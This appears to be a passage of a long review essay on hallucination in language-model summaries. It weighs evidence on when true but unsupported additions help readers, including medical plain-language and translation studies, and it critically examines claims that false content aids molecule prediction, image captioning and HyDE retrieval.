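Some current detectors deliberately apply only one standard. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from factuality and aims to detect only failures of faithfulness, in summaries, answers to questions and text based on retrieved documents. If the source gives neither first name, such a detector would count the correct "Jean-Claude Juncker" and the incorrect "Jean-Paul Juncker" as the same kind of error.

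A detector that separates them has to make two checks in order:

1. Split the summary into individual claims.
2. Compare each claim with the source and set aside those that it supports.
3. Search for outside evidence about the remaining claims.
4. Label each of these true, false or unverifiable.

A detector that skipped the second step would confirm that Juncker was President of the European Commission but miss that the article never says so. The models in Peisakhovsky and colleagues' study also had a blind spot at this step, so if a language model carries it out, it will mark many true additions as supported and never pass them to the search.

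Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, applied both standards to compare human-written summaries with those of leading models from early 2026, but did not label individual additions. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, and the comparison covered five datasets. Four automatic checkers split each summary into claims and looked for evidence outside the source. All four gave the human summaries higher scores on average, by 0.04 to 0.13.

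The researchers also repeated the comparison using only the source as evidence. The human summaries then fell below the models' average on only one dataset, SciNews. Its instructions were the only ones that invited writers to explain technical terms, while the other four prompts told the models to add nothing. The human summaries on SciNews recovered once outside evidence counted, as one would expect if their writers had added correct explanations that the source didn't contain.

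Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that people more often add useful context, while models more often make things up. The SciNews result fits the conclusion about people. The conclusion about models is less certain, because the scores cover every claim in a summary, not only the additions. A model could score lower for misrepresenting the source, or for making a correct claim about a document too obscure for the checkers to find any evidence. Updating the figure of one half for these models would require running the outside search on only the claims that the source doesn't support, and reporting how many were true.

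## When does true but unsupported content help the reader?

True additions help readers who lack the background that the additions supply, at least when a knowledgeable person wrote them. In two randomised studies with more than 4,000 readers, those given a short added explanation learned what it explained. The evidence on additions by language models is weaker, because researchers have mostly checked whether the additions are true or asked people whether they like them. Nobody seems to have run the most direct test, which would give one group a model's summary with its true additions and another group the same summary without them.

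### Three claims in one argument

Maynez and colleagues accept additions that are true and improve the summary, since people also draw on what they know when they summarise. Cao and colleagues go further and argue that many true additions help readers understand the summary. For example, adding the words "European Commission President" shows a reader who has never heard of "Mr Juncker" why his speech is news.

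This argument contains three separate claims:

1. The additions that models make are often true.
2. True additions tell readers something useful that they didn't already know.
3. Readers are better off overall, even after counting the false additions and the extra reading.

Cao and colleagues tested the first claim and found that about half of the names, places, dates and numbers that one model added were true. They support the second with a single persuasive example, the one about Juncker. Maynez and colleagues set the condition that the summary gets better, which covers the second and third claims. Their study couldn't test either, because they told annotators to ignore every aspect of quality except hallucination. The "benign" label in FaithBench comes a little closer, but it records what annotators thought a reader would accept and doesn't measure what readers learned.

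Content that the source doesn't support can be true without helping the reader. For example, if a summary for British readers adds that London is in England, the addition is true but useless to them because they already know it.

### What readers learn from an added explanation

The best evidence for the second claim comes from research on plain-language summaries, which present scientific findings to readers without scientific training. Kerwer, Stoll and colleagues (2021), in *How to Put It Plainly?*, ran two randomised studies in Germany using summaries of psychological meta-analyses. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, so it is usually better evidence than any one of them. Researchers write these articles for each other and seldom explain this, so a strict faithfulness check would flag such an explanation in a summary.

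In the first study, which had 2,288 participants, only some of the summaries included such an explanation. The explanation raised the share of correct answers about what the researchers had done from 35.5% to 45.9%, and on a question about what a meta-analysis is, from 62.9% to 68.6%. When choosing between evidence from a meta-analysis and evidence from a single study, participants who had read the explanation leaned slightly more towards the meta-analysis, by about 0.2 points on an eight-point scale. The explanation had no significant effect on how well participants understood the findings themselves.

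Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues (2024), in *Equivalent user experience and improved community augmented meta-analyses knowledge*, found the same pattern with 2,041 participants. Some summaries included information about meta-analyses that researchers keep updating as new studies appear, and readers of those summaries answered a question about this type of meta-analysis more accurately.

Both results give the second claim limited support. People learned what the added text said, which is valuable if they needed to know it. The researchers had chosen explanations they thought readers would need, and content that a model adds without such selection won't necessarily be as useful.

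Kerwer and colleagues also compared ways to handle technical terms such as "secure attachment". One version left them unexplained, another explained them in a glossary, and a third replaced them with everyday words such as "feeling safe in relationships".

| Version | Correct answers about the findings |
|---|---|
| Terms left unexplained | 63.6% |
| Terms explained in a glossary | 62.0% |
| Terms replaced with everyday words | 68.8% |

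Readers rated both the glossary and the replacement versions as easier to understand than the unexplained one, but only the replacements improved their answers. The glossary had some technical problems, which may have made it less effective. Replacing a term also takes background knowledge, because the writer has to know what it means. But the result is a paraphrase, which Maynez and colleagues count as supported by the source, so the most effective use of outside knowledge sometimes adds no unsupported content.

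More explanation can also make a summary less accessible. In the second study, which had 2,211 participants, Kerwer and colleagues varied how summaries presented statistics. The simpler summaries scored 6.1 out of 8 for accessibility when they gave a number and described the size of the effect in words. Adding a glossary of statistical terms lowered the score to 5.7.

### Plain-language medical summaries

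Patients often need explanations that the medical literature leaves out. In *FactPICO*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024) had three language models write plain-language summaries of 115 clinical trial abstracts. One trial tested botulinum toxin for neck pain in chronic whiplash syndrome, and GPT-4's summary added that whiplash is an injury that happens when your head jerks hard. The abstract doesn't explain this, but a patient might not understand the summary without it.

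Two medical students in their fifth year marked the added content and judged whether it was correct.

| Model | False additions | Summaries with at least one | Reading level compared with the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 8 | 7.0% | 0.6 school grades harder |
| GPT-4 | 53 | 31.3% | 2.9 grades easier |
| Llama-2 | 57 | 38.3% | 2.9 grades easier |

(At one point the paper describes the 31.3% as a share of all GPT-4's additions. It has to be a share of summaries, because 36 out of 115 gives exactly that figure, while 53 false additions out of any whole number does not.)

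Alpaca made few false additions largely because it copied much of the abstract, which left its summaries hard to read. The two models that simplified the text also added more falsehoods, some of which could affect a patient's decisions. For example, one abstract said that a study aimed to find out whether the drug raloxifene protects the bones of diabetes-prone rats. Llama-2 wrote that raloxifene can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones, which presents the study's question as a finding and omits that the subjects were rats.

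What counts as an "addition" is unclear here too. Joseph and colleagues treat "wisdom teeth" as added information where the abstract has "third molars", although the two terms mean the same thing.

### Do patients understand more?

Joseph and colleagues measured accuracy but not whether the summaries helped anyone. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, tested 150 people without medical training on summaries of 50 abstracts. Each abstract had one summary written by a person and six written by a language model, each with different instructions. Readers rated the human and model summaries about equally, but they answered multiple-choice questions more accurately after reading the human ones. The human summaries were also the shortest on average.

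Guo, Sohn and colleagues also asked whether the summary added the background that readers needed. Higher ratings on this question went with better comprehension, as the second claim predicts, but comprehension was linked about as strongly to simplicity, coherence and every other quality they asked about. The link could also run the other way, since people who have understood a text may be more inclined to say that it gave them enough background. More tellingly, when the researchers instructed the model to be informative, readers rated its summaries lower for helpful background than the human ones, so the extra information was evidently not what readers needed.

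*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for comprehension. Its 50 participants first read three summaries by experts. For three other abstracts, they asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote each of them a personal summary. Comprehension scores averaged 9.03 for the experts' summaries and 9.83 for the personal ones. Scores rose for 27 people and fell for 13.

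The tailored explanations may not have caused the improvement, since Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions also differed in length, style and interactivity. Participants had discussed the research with the chatbot before the test, which could have taught them the answers. They also always did the experts' summaries first, so practice may have helped. For the five people whose scores fell most, the researchers found that some of the conversations had introduced speculation or moved away from the main findings.

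A second experiment by Chan and colleagues shows a drawback of giving readers what they ask for. They had five models write summaries with and without information about the reader, then sorted the claims into simplifications, which they checked against the abstract, and explanations, which they checked against five extracts from the medical research database PubMed. These standards are sensible because an explanation is supposed to go beyond the abstract.

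| GPT-5.2's summaries | Without a reader profile | With a reader profile |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' requests for extra help that the summary met | 32.9% | 55.4% |
| Simplifications that the abstract supported | 97.6% | 95.2% |
| Explanations that the extracts confirmed | 64.2% | 50.9% |

With a profile, the model met many more of the reader's requests, but a smaller share of its explanations could be confirmed. Some unconfirmed explanations may still be true, because five extracts from research papers may well not include a basic definition. The share of true explanations is therefore probably higher than the share confirmed. GPT-5.2 checked the explanations, including its own, but the other four models showed the same fall in confirmed explanations, so the fall is unlikely to be specific to GPT-5.2.

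Experts have mixed views on whether additions are useful. In *Evaluating large language models for lay summaries of radiology reports*, Tasneem, van der Pol and colleagues (2026) asked two radiologists in advanced training whether summaries for patients offered "beneficial supplementary information" that wasn't in the report's conclusion. Both said yes for 57% of the summaries by Gemini 1.5 Flash, the highest share among five models, and for 9% of those by Llama 3.1, the lowest. The two doctors' scores barely correlated, and no patients took part. The models had seen each report's detailed findings as well as its conclusion, so some of the "supplementary" information may have come from the source.

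How much help readers need depends on what they already know. *Know Your Audience* (2024) compared machine-written summaries at three levels of complexity. Readers least familiar with the topic did significantly better with the simplest version, while the version made no significant difference for the most familiar readers. The experiment tested complexity rather than added content, but an added definition of whiplash should similarly be essential for some patients and a waste of time for a physiotherapist.

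### Background for foreign readers

Translators face the same decision. A French article can mention "Matignon" without explanation because French readers know it means the prime minister's office. A translator might add that explanation for readers abroad, which translation scholars call *explicitation*. The original sentence doesn't state the added information, but the addition gives foreign readers knowledge the author assumed readers already had.

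This may be the best justification for true additions in general. Writers leave out whatever they expect their audience to know, and a summary or translation often has a different audience. The article about Juncker is also an example, because its original readers had already seen the introductory sentence. An addition is easier to defend if the original audience already knew it.

*Bridging Background Knowledge Gaps in Translation with Automatic Explicitation* (2023) describes a system that makes such additions automatically. Human translators judged the additions, and a question-answering program tried to answer questions with and without them. The system did well on both tests. However, a program that lacks a fact is a poor substitute for a foreign reader who lacks it, and the paper leaves a test with human readers to future work. A translator also needs information that isn't in the source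 text because, as the paper points out, they have to imagine a reader, predict what that reader knows and avoid explaining too much.

### What a conversation suggests but doesn't state

People in conversation also leave out what they both know. The philosopher Paul Grice described this as a norm of cooperative speech, in which speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. Someone reading a summary of the conversation may not share that knowledge, so it may help to fill in the gaps.

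In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) found that language models often include conclusions that a conversation suggests but gives no direct evidence for, which they call *circumstantial inferences*. In one dialogue, Greg calls Betsy "honey" and says he has to work late, and they argue about who will collect Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son". Neither Greg nor Betsy says so, though most readers would assume it.

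In one study, linguists marked the unsupported parts of summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca, and these errors were then sorted by type. About 38% were circumstantial inferences, compared with 1% of the errors by BART, an older model. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an error.

These inferences are more sensible than most hallucinations, but they can rest on very little evidence. In another dialogue, Cameron calls Peyton "honey", and the summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter. The same word suggested a spouse in the first conversation. Describing Peyton as a daughter presents a good guess as a fact, and the reader can't tell that it was a guess.

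Ferracane and colleagues think such inferences may be reasonable in everyday chat, but they didn't test whether the inferences helped readers. They also couldn't always have checked whether the inferences were true, because linguists had invented many of the conversations for a dataset. If Greg and Betsy are fictional, for example, there is no fact about Johnny's parents beyond what the text suggests.

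A wrong inference can do more harm in a summary of a medical consultation. Ferracane and colleagues give the example of a model inferring that a patient has diabetes because the conversation was about blood sugar. Even a medically informed inference can be wrong. A summary can safely add that a patient with type 1 diabetes depends on insulin, but adding this for a patient with type 2 diabetes, who may not, could be a serious mistake.

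### Can readers tell what was added?

One objection to additions is that they look like the rest of the summary. A reader may credit the BBC with a statement the model added, and can't tell true additions from false ones without looking them up.

Many readers won't mind the first problem, because someone who reads a news summary usually wants to know what happened, not what a particular article contained. The second problem is harder to dismiss. When about half of a model's additions are false, as in Cao and colleagues' sample, a reader who can't tell which ones are false has good reason to distrust all of them.

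Some evidence suggests that people notice this. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, asked 193 people to rate chatbots' answers from −1 to +1. On average, participants rated factual accuracy (0.34) higher than how easily they could verify the sources (0.18) or whether the presentation was free of deception (0.09). The sessions were designed to provoke hallucinations, and the participants were not judging summaries, so the ratings are weak evidence about everyday use.

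Readers also can't rely on their overall impressions to protect them. Chan and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how well participants understood the summaries and how highly they rated them, including on how faithful the summaries seemed.

### True statements that mislead or go out of date

A true statement can also leave readers with a false belief. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter, in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives an example from a basketball report: "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Most readers would assume the two were teammates, but Thomas scored his 15 points for the other team. Reiter thinks any statement that makes readers believe something untrue should count as a hallucination, even if it is literally true.

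The number in the sentence about Thomas comes from the game's statistics, so the sentence isn't an addition, and it is both faithful and factual. Additions carry the same risk, because the writer chooses which outside facts to place next to the source's claims. One abstract in FactPICO concluded that morphine injections into the knee were possibly better than steroids for patients with osteoarthritis. GPT-4 added that such an injection could help "granny or grandpa". The medical student who assessed this called it technically true, but labelled it non-factual because it was bad advice.

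Writers should consider what readers will conclude, as well as whether each sentence is true. A good human editor does this, but it is difficult for an automatic checker that splits a summary into separate claims, because splitting removes the context that makes a true claim misleading. For example, "Isaiah Thomas scored 15 points" is correct on its own, even if the surrounding text leads readers to a false conclusion.

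Facts also go out of date. Juncker was President of the European Commission when the BBC published its article, but left office in 2019. A summary written today would need to say "then President", and a model that relies on old training data may give someone a title they no longer hold. This is a reason to choose additions carefully rather than avoid them altogether. Some additions, such as the meaning of "whiplash", will be the same in ten years. For a fact that changes, a writer can add a date or state the fact as of the source's date.

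### When readers need a record of the source

Some readers consult a summary to learn what the source said. Suppose a witness tells the police about seeing a blue van, and a summary of the statement adds, correctly, that the van belonged to the suspect. The summary suggests that the witness knew whose van it was. Although the addition is true and relevant, it damages the record because a court needs to know what the witness knew.

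The same applies to a doctor's notes. A later doctor who reads that a patient "has diabetes" needs to know whether someone diagnosed it or a model inferred it from a conversation. Reiter stresses that errors in such notes differ greatly in severity. Wrongly recording that a patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong treatment, but wrongly recording that the patient's wife was vomiting probably wouldn't.

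Defenders of additions can accept all of this, because their argument is about summaries for readers who want to understand a subject. A hospital may need two kinds of text from the same consultation: notes for the medical record that contain nothing extra, and a letter to the patient that explains the terms. Whether additions are appropriate depends more on the summary's purpose than on its field, so a ban throughout medicine would also exclude helpful explanations such as the definition of whiplash.

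### Labels, citations and hedges

If the problem is that additions look like source content, a writer could mark them. Editors already do this when they put square brackets around a word they insert into a quotation. Marking additions keeps the background separate from the record, so it also answers the objection about witnesses and medical notes.

A general notice probably isn't enough. Jonas and colleagues gave some readers a disclaimer saying that the summary's writers had only translated the original research into plain language and hadn't conducted or checked it. The disclaimer didn't improve readers' answers to questions about who had written what or how much had been checked. A notice that a summary "may include background information" could fail in the same way. Labels on individual additions might work better because they appear where the reader needs them, but the experiment didn't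 test those.

Another advantage of a citation is that a reader can check it. However, Müller and colleagues warn that a system can display a citation more easily than a user can verify it, so citations may increase trust more than reliability.

The third option is to express doubt. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) suggest redefining hallucinations as errors that a model states with confidence. On this view, "probably their son" is a hypothesis the reader can weigh, even if it turns out to be wrong. They stress that hedging every claim equally would be useless. Each hedge has to reflect how sure the model is of that claim.

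A model's confidence only partly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues looked at this separation using a measure called AUROC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. On realistic factual questions, published results mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. A reader who trusted only the unhedged claims would therefore still run into some errors and would doubt many true claims.

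### How accurate do additions need to be?

A simple calculation shows how these considerations fit together. It is an illustration, because nobody has measured the benefits and costs that it uses.

Suppose that each true addition gives the reader a benefit *b*, each false one does harm *c*, and an addition has probability *p* of being true. The average effect of making the addition is

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

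This is positive only if

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If a false addition does as much harm as a true one does good, additions help the reader on average only when more than 50% of them are true. If a false addition does three times as much harm, the threshold is 75%. If it does nine times as much, which might be realistic for advice about medication, the threshold is 90%.

The available measurements can be turned around to show how harmful a false addition could be before a model should stop making them.

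| Additions | Share true or confirmed | Adding pays if a false addition does less harm than |
|---|---|---|
| BART's names, places, dates and numbers (Cao and colleagues) | 51% | 1.0 times the benefit of a true one |
| GPT-4o's explanations, no reader profile (Chan and colleagues) | 67% | 2.0 times |
| GPT-5.2's explanations, no reader profile (Chan and colleagues) | 64% | 1.8 times |
| GPT-5.2's explanations, with a reader profile (Chan and colleagues) | 51% | 1.0 times |

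None of these shares reaches the 75% threshold. It is fairly safe to conclude that BART's readers would have been better off without the additions, unless a false name harms them no more than a true one helps. The conclusion is much less certain for the newer models, because their figures count only explanations that five extracts could confirm. If half of GPT-5.2's unconfirmed explanations without a profile were also true, its share would be 82%, above the threshold.

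In FactPICO, GPT-4 made 53 false additions in 115 summaries. If each did three times as much harm as a useful true addition did good, GPT-4 would have needed 159 useful true additions to offset the harm, or about 1.4 per summary. That seems achievable for a model that explains medical terms, though not every true addition would be useful.

The formula is too generous to additions in one respect, because it treats them as free apart from the risk of error. Each one also takes time to read, and in a medical or legal record it obscures what the source said. If every addition has a fixed cost *a*, the condition becomes

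*p* > (*c* + *a*) / (*b* + *c*).

When *c* is three times *b*, setting *a* to a fifth of *b* raises the threshold from 75% to 80%. If *a* is as large as *b*, the threshold reaches 100% and even a perfectly accurate model should add nothing. The witness statement is such a case, because the objection to additions doesn't depend on whether they are true.

In another respect the calculation is too pessimistic, because a model doesn't have to make all of its additions or none of them. Yona and colleagues simulate a model that answers questions with 75% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, it has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. They present this as a heavy price. But suppose that the answers were additions to summaries, with false ones three times as harmful as true ones were helpful. Out of 100 additions, 75 would be true and 25 false, so making all of them would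 bring no net benefit:

75*b* − 25 × 3*b* = 0.

The selective model would keep about 36 true additions and 2 false ones:

36*b* − 2 × 3*b* = 30*b*.

It would lose more than half of its useful additions and still leave readers clearly better off. It could include some of the additions it withheld if it labeled or hedged them. If marking a doubtful addition this way halved the harm when it was false and left the benefit unchanged, the threshold for including it would fall from 75% to 60%.

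## Can false content be useful?

False content can be useful when a later step takes something from it and discards the rest, but there is little good evidence that its falsity is what helps. The claim that false content is useful is stronger than the claim that true additions are. A reader benefits from believing a true addition, such as that Mr Juncker is President of the European Commission, but nobody benefits from believing in an MP called "Zac Goldwin", so any value a false statement has must come from what a person or program does with it next.

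### Wrong descriptions of molecules

The most direct test comes from chemistry. Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Hallucinations Help?*, had language models describe molecules, mostly wrongly, and tested whether the descriptions helped models predict what the molecules do. The experiment had three steps:

1. A model receives a molecule as a SMILES string, a notation that spells out atoms and bonds in a line of text (ethanol is "CCO"), and describes it in ordinary language.
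2. A model receives the string, the description and a yes/no question, such as whether the molecule can get from the blood into the brain.
3. The researchers compare its answers with the known ones.

Seven models wrote descriptions, and each then answered questions using its own descriptions and those of the others. The five tasks covered entry to the brain, activity against HIV, failure in clinical trials because of toxicity, side effects on the reproductive system or breast, and toxicity to mitochondria. For comparison, the models also answered with the string alone, with text from MolT5 (a model trained to describe molecules), and with accurate text from PubChem, a public chemistry database.

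The results are ROC-AUC scores. This is another name for AUROC, the measure that Yona and colleagues used, and here it shows how well a model ranks molecules. Let *s*(*x*) be how strongly the model favours "yes" for molecule *x*. Pick one molecule *x*⁺ that has the property and one molecule *x*⁻ that lacks it, both at random. Then

ROC-AUC = *P*(*s*(*x*⁺) > *s*(*x*⁻)) + ½ *P*(*s*(*x*⁺) = *s*(*x*⁻)).

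The scores are percentages, so guessing gives 50, and a score below 50 means the model tends to rank molecules the wrong way round. The table gives averages over the five tasks.

| Model answering | String alone | With GPT-4o's descriptions | With PubChem text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.21 | 52.25 | 60.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.71 | 55.91 | 64.08 |
| Ministral-8B | 56.62 | 59.39 | 62.25 |
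| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 44.13 | 53.69 | 45.47 |
| ChemLLM-7B | 46.34 | 51.28 | 54.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.97 | 54.57 | 64.98 |
| GPT-4o | 49.91 | 55.26 | 56.08 |
| Average | 50.56 | 54.62 | 58.31 |

GPT-4o's descriptions raised the scores of six of the seven models. Yuan and colleagues emphasise Falcon3-Mamba-7B, which gained 9.55 points and did better with these descriptions than with PubChem's facts.

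Falcon started below chance, which makes that gain less impressive. Reversing all of its original answers would have scored 55.87, more than it achieved with the descriptions. Nobody could have known in advance to reverse them, but the comparison shows that a model could reach the improved score with little knowledge of chemistry. The two models with the lowest initial scores gained the most, while Llama-3-8B, which had the highest, lost almost nine points.

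Accurate text also worked better. Every model except Falcon did better with PubChem's text than with descriptions from any of the seven models. PubChem covered only 88% of the molecules, so a drug researcher would sometimes need another source, but the results are no reason to prefer a wrong description when a correct one is available.

Some of the test sets were also very small. The one for failed clinical trials had 148 molecules, only 11 of which had failed. For a model that guesses, the standard error of ROC-AUC with *m* positive and *n* negative cases is

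√((*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*)),

which here comes to about 9 points. Falcon's score on this task rose from 31.72 to 53.55, and this one jump accounts for 46% of its average gain.

### Did the errors help?

To show that the descriptions were hallucinated, Yuan and colleagues used an automatic detector to measure their consistency with MolT5's descriptions. Average scores ranged from 7% to 21%. But these scores don't measure accuracy, because MolT5 is also a language model and can be wrong, and a correct description that mentions different facts would also score low. Many of the descriptions certainly contained errors, but the scores can't be used to count them.

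Yuan and colleagues also collected 18,872 "beneficial" descriptions, which made Falcon more confident in the right answer than any of the three comparison prompts did. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, classified 85% of these as misdescribing the molecule's structure. This doesn't show that structural errors help, since Yuan and colleagues don't report how common they were among the descriptions that weren't beneficial.

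Another possible explanation for the counts is that the descriptions made Falcon more likely to answer "no", whatever the molecule. Of Ministral's descriptions, 87.6% were beneficial on the HIV task, where 96% of the correct answers are "no", and 16.1% were beneficial on the task about entry to the brain, where only 16% of the correct answers are "no". Any text that made Falcon more likely to answer "no" would produce much the same pattern. A uniform shift of this kind would make the count of beneficial descriptions meaningless, but it wouldn't change ROC-AUC, which depends only on how the molecules are ranked.

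The experiment needed a control with irrelevant text, but Yuan and colleagues didn't run one. They could have attached each description to the wrong molecule or shuffled its words. If the scores had still risen, the content of the descriptions couldn't have been the cause. They also didn't test descriptions with only the errors corrected, which would have isolated the effect of the errors.

They did vary the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's writing is. As Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions became more random, they agreed slightly less with MolT5's, and the scores fell from 57.10 at the lowest temperature to 54.20 at the highest. If errors were what helped, one might expect the scores to rise, although the change in agreement was small.

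This experiment also casts doubt on how repeatable the results are. With its own descriptions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.02 at a temperature of 0.5 and 56.05 at 0.7, but only 46.57 at 0.6 in the main experiment. Either some labels in the paper are mixed up, or apparently similar runs can differ by about as much as Falcon gained.

### Captions that go beyond the picture

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger, better-controlled experiment in *HIVE*. They had models write several captions for the same input, using the same prompt each time, and labeled each caption as faithful to the input or hallucinated by a vote of three automatic detectors. A model then answered a yes/no question about the input with the help of either a faithful or a hallucinated caption. Five of the nine tasks used only text, and four used images.

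On the text tasks, hallucinated captions did better than faithful ones in 20 of 35 comparisons, not far from an even split. On one of these tasks, again about which molecules enter the brain, GPT-4o was 6.66 percentage points more accurate with hallucinated captions, but the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were 13.80 and 11.65 points less accurate.

On the image tasks, hallucinated captions worked better than faithful ones in 14 of 16 comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. When GPT-4o distinguished two diseases of tomato leaves, its accuracy was 62.73% with faithful captions and 77.41% with hallucinated ones. For telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, the figures were 63.88% and 75.64%.

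These captions were not necessarily false, because He and colleagues count speculative or unverifiable content as hallucination, and some speculation is correct. In one of their examples, the faithful caption describes a skin lesion as asymmetrical with irregular borders, and the model wrongly concludes that it is malignant. The hallucinated caption adds a feature of the blood vessels that suggests a harmless growth, and the model correctly answers "benign". The added detail isn't faithful to the image, but it points to the right diagnosis, and a caption writer that guesses the diagnosis has already done part of the task.

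Other examples are plainly false. One caption described a depth map, an image that records distances, as the outline of a robot on wheels. This helped a model answer correctly that a robotic gripper could pick up the object. The faithful caption described only grey gradients and claw-like shapes, so naming any solid object may have been enough.

He and colleagues also replaced the detectors with a random sorter, and the difference between the two groups of captions almost disappeared. So the captions the detectors labeled hallucinated did differ from the others in a way that mattered. They might have mattered because they were more specific or gave more definite answers, rather than because they were wrong. Only a comparison with corrected captions could settle this.

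The main results compare hallucinated captions with faithful ones but leave out the models' accuracy with no caption, so it is unclear whether the hallucinated captions raised accuracy or the faithful ones lowered it. They also use the temperature at which hallucinated captions did best. On the tomato leaves, hallucinated captions were 14.68 points better at a temperature of 0.6 but 4.46 points worse at 0.3. He and colleagues say their findings are not a case for making models hallucinate on purpose.

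### Searching with an invented answer

Search engines offer a clearer case of a program using text that may be false. Many turn each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for documents whose embeddings are close to the query's. This can work badly for questions, because a short question often doesn't look much like the page that answers it.

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, get round this by searching with an invented answer. Their method, Hypothetical Document Embeddings (HyDE), works as follows:

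1. A language model writes *N* passages, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, that answer the question *q*. They may contain false details.
2. An encoder *f* converts the passages and the question into embeddings, and the system averages them:

   *v* = [*f*(*d*₁) + … + *f*(*d*ₙ) + *f*(*q*)] / (*N* + 1)

3. The search engine returns the real documents whose embeddings are most similar to *v*.

Suppose someone asks when the Tay Bridge collapsed, and the model writes a passage about a storm, a train and the city of Dundee that gives the year as 1881. The correct year is 1879. The passage still resembles a real article about the disaster, so a search for similar text finds that article. The user reads the correct date there and never has to see the invented passage.

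Gao and colleagues found that HyDE raised nDCG@10 from 44.5 to 61.3 on one set of web searches, using the same encoder. This score measures the quality of the first ten results and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top. The researchers expected the encoder to filter out false details, because an embedding is too compressed to keep everything in a passage.

But HyDE may work mainly because much of what the model writes is true. In *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested this on the task of finding evidence for or against claims being fact-checked. They used a language model to check whether each invented passage contained any sentence that followed from the real evidence. The table gives the share of relevant documents that appeared in the top five results when GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages.

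| Search method | FEVER (Wikipedia) | SciFact (research abstracts) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 26.8% | 55.1% |
| HyDE, all claims | 37.3% | 61.2% |
| HyDE, passage has a sentence that follows from the evidence | 40.0% | 68.4% |
| HyDE, passage has no such sentence | 23.4% | 50.8% |

For FEVER, 83.5% of the passages contained such a sentence. The model had probably been trained on the relevant Wikipedia pages and was repeating part of their content. When a passage contained nothing from the evidence, HyDE did worse than the average search without it.

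The comparison isn't quite fair to HyDE, because the first row covers all claims. Claims a model knows nothing about may also be harder for an ordinary search, and Yoon and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation. Still, HyDE seems to tolerate false details rather than benefit from them. It may also help least with obscure or recent subjects, where searchers most need help.

HyDE is safe because it keeps the invented passage separate from the final answer. *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (2026), a comparison of search methods for financial documents, uses one prompt to request a passage that includes "specific numbers" before the model has seen any documents. Another prompt instructs the model to answer only from the retrieved documents, or to reply "UNANSWERABLE" if they don't contain the answer. An invented revenue figure can therefore affect which documents the system retrieves, but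 it isn't part of the material the model answers from.

### Proteins that nobody has made yet

Protein design is another frequent example, but there "hallucination" is the name of a method. *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) lists the discovery of new proteins among the uses of hallucination, citing the 2021 *Nature* paper *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*. The method starts with a random sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A program changes the sequence a little at a time and keeps changes that lead a neural network to predict a better-defined structure. Researchers then make some of the resulting proteins in the laboratory to see whether they fold as predicted.

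By design, the new sequence doesn't match any known protein. It isn't a false statement, because nobody claims that the protein already exists. The network's prediction of how it will fold can be false, but the laboratory test will reveal the error. The example supports using neural networks to propose candidates for testing, but it provides little evidence about whether a chatbot's factual errors have value.

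### Stories and creativity

Sui and colleagues make a broader case for hallucination, arguing that people use stories to make sense of the world and fill gaps in what they know, and that language models do something similar when they hallucinate. Removing every hallucination might therefore damage a model's ability to tell a coherent story.

To test part of this, they trained a classifier on Reddit posts to recognise stories. They then used it to give replies from three collections of conversations a "narrativity" score from 0 to 1.

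| Collection | Who wrote the hallucinated replies | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

Hallucinated replies were more like stories in all three collections, but the difference was smallest in the only one where a modern language model wrote them. FaithDial is based on Wizard of Wikipedia, where Dziri and colleagues found that many "hallucinations" were crowdworkers' opinions and personal experiences. A remark about one's own childhood would score as more story-like than a fact from an encyclopedia, even if the remark were true.

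Sui and colleagues also found that more story-like replies were more coherent. The relationship was statistically significant but tiny, with a pseudo-*R*² of 0.004. How story-like a reply was explained almost none of the differences in coherence. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that people benefit from such replies, and plan to test this.

Even if readers benefit from stories, that doesn't show they benefit from false ones, because a true account can also be a story. Sui and colleagues cite evidence that stories are persuasive, particularly about health, and count this as a benefit of stories, but a false medical claim is more dangerous when it is persuasive.

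Fiction is different, because readers don't expect it to be true. For *Purposefully Induced Psychosis (PIP)*, Pilcher and Tütüncü (2025) trained a small Llama model on 5,000 examples of surreal writing, such as a description of what a supernova tastes like. They compare the results to stage magic, in which the audience agrees to be deceived. They recommend clear labels and separate "imaginative" and "factual" modes so users know which kind of answer they are getting. Ten early users gave encouraging comments, and one described the experience as "being nudged sideways, off-script in the best way". But the trial was informal and had no comparison group, so it can't show that the model made anyone more creative.

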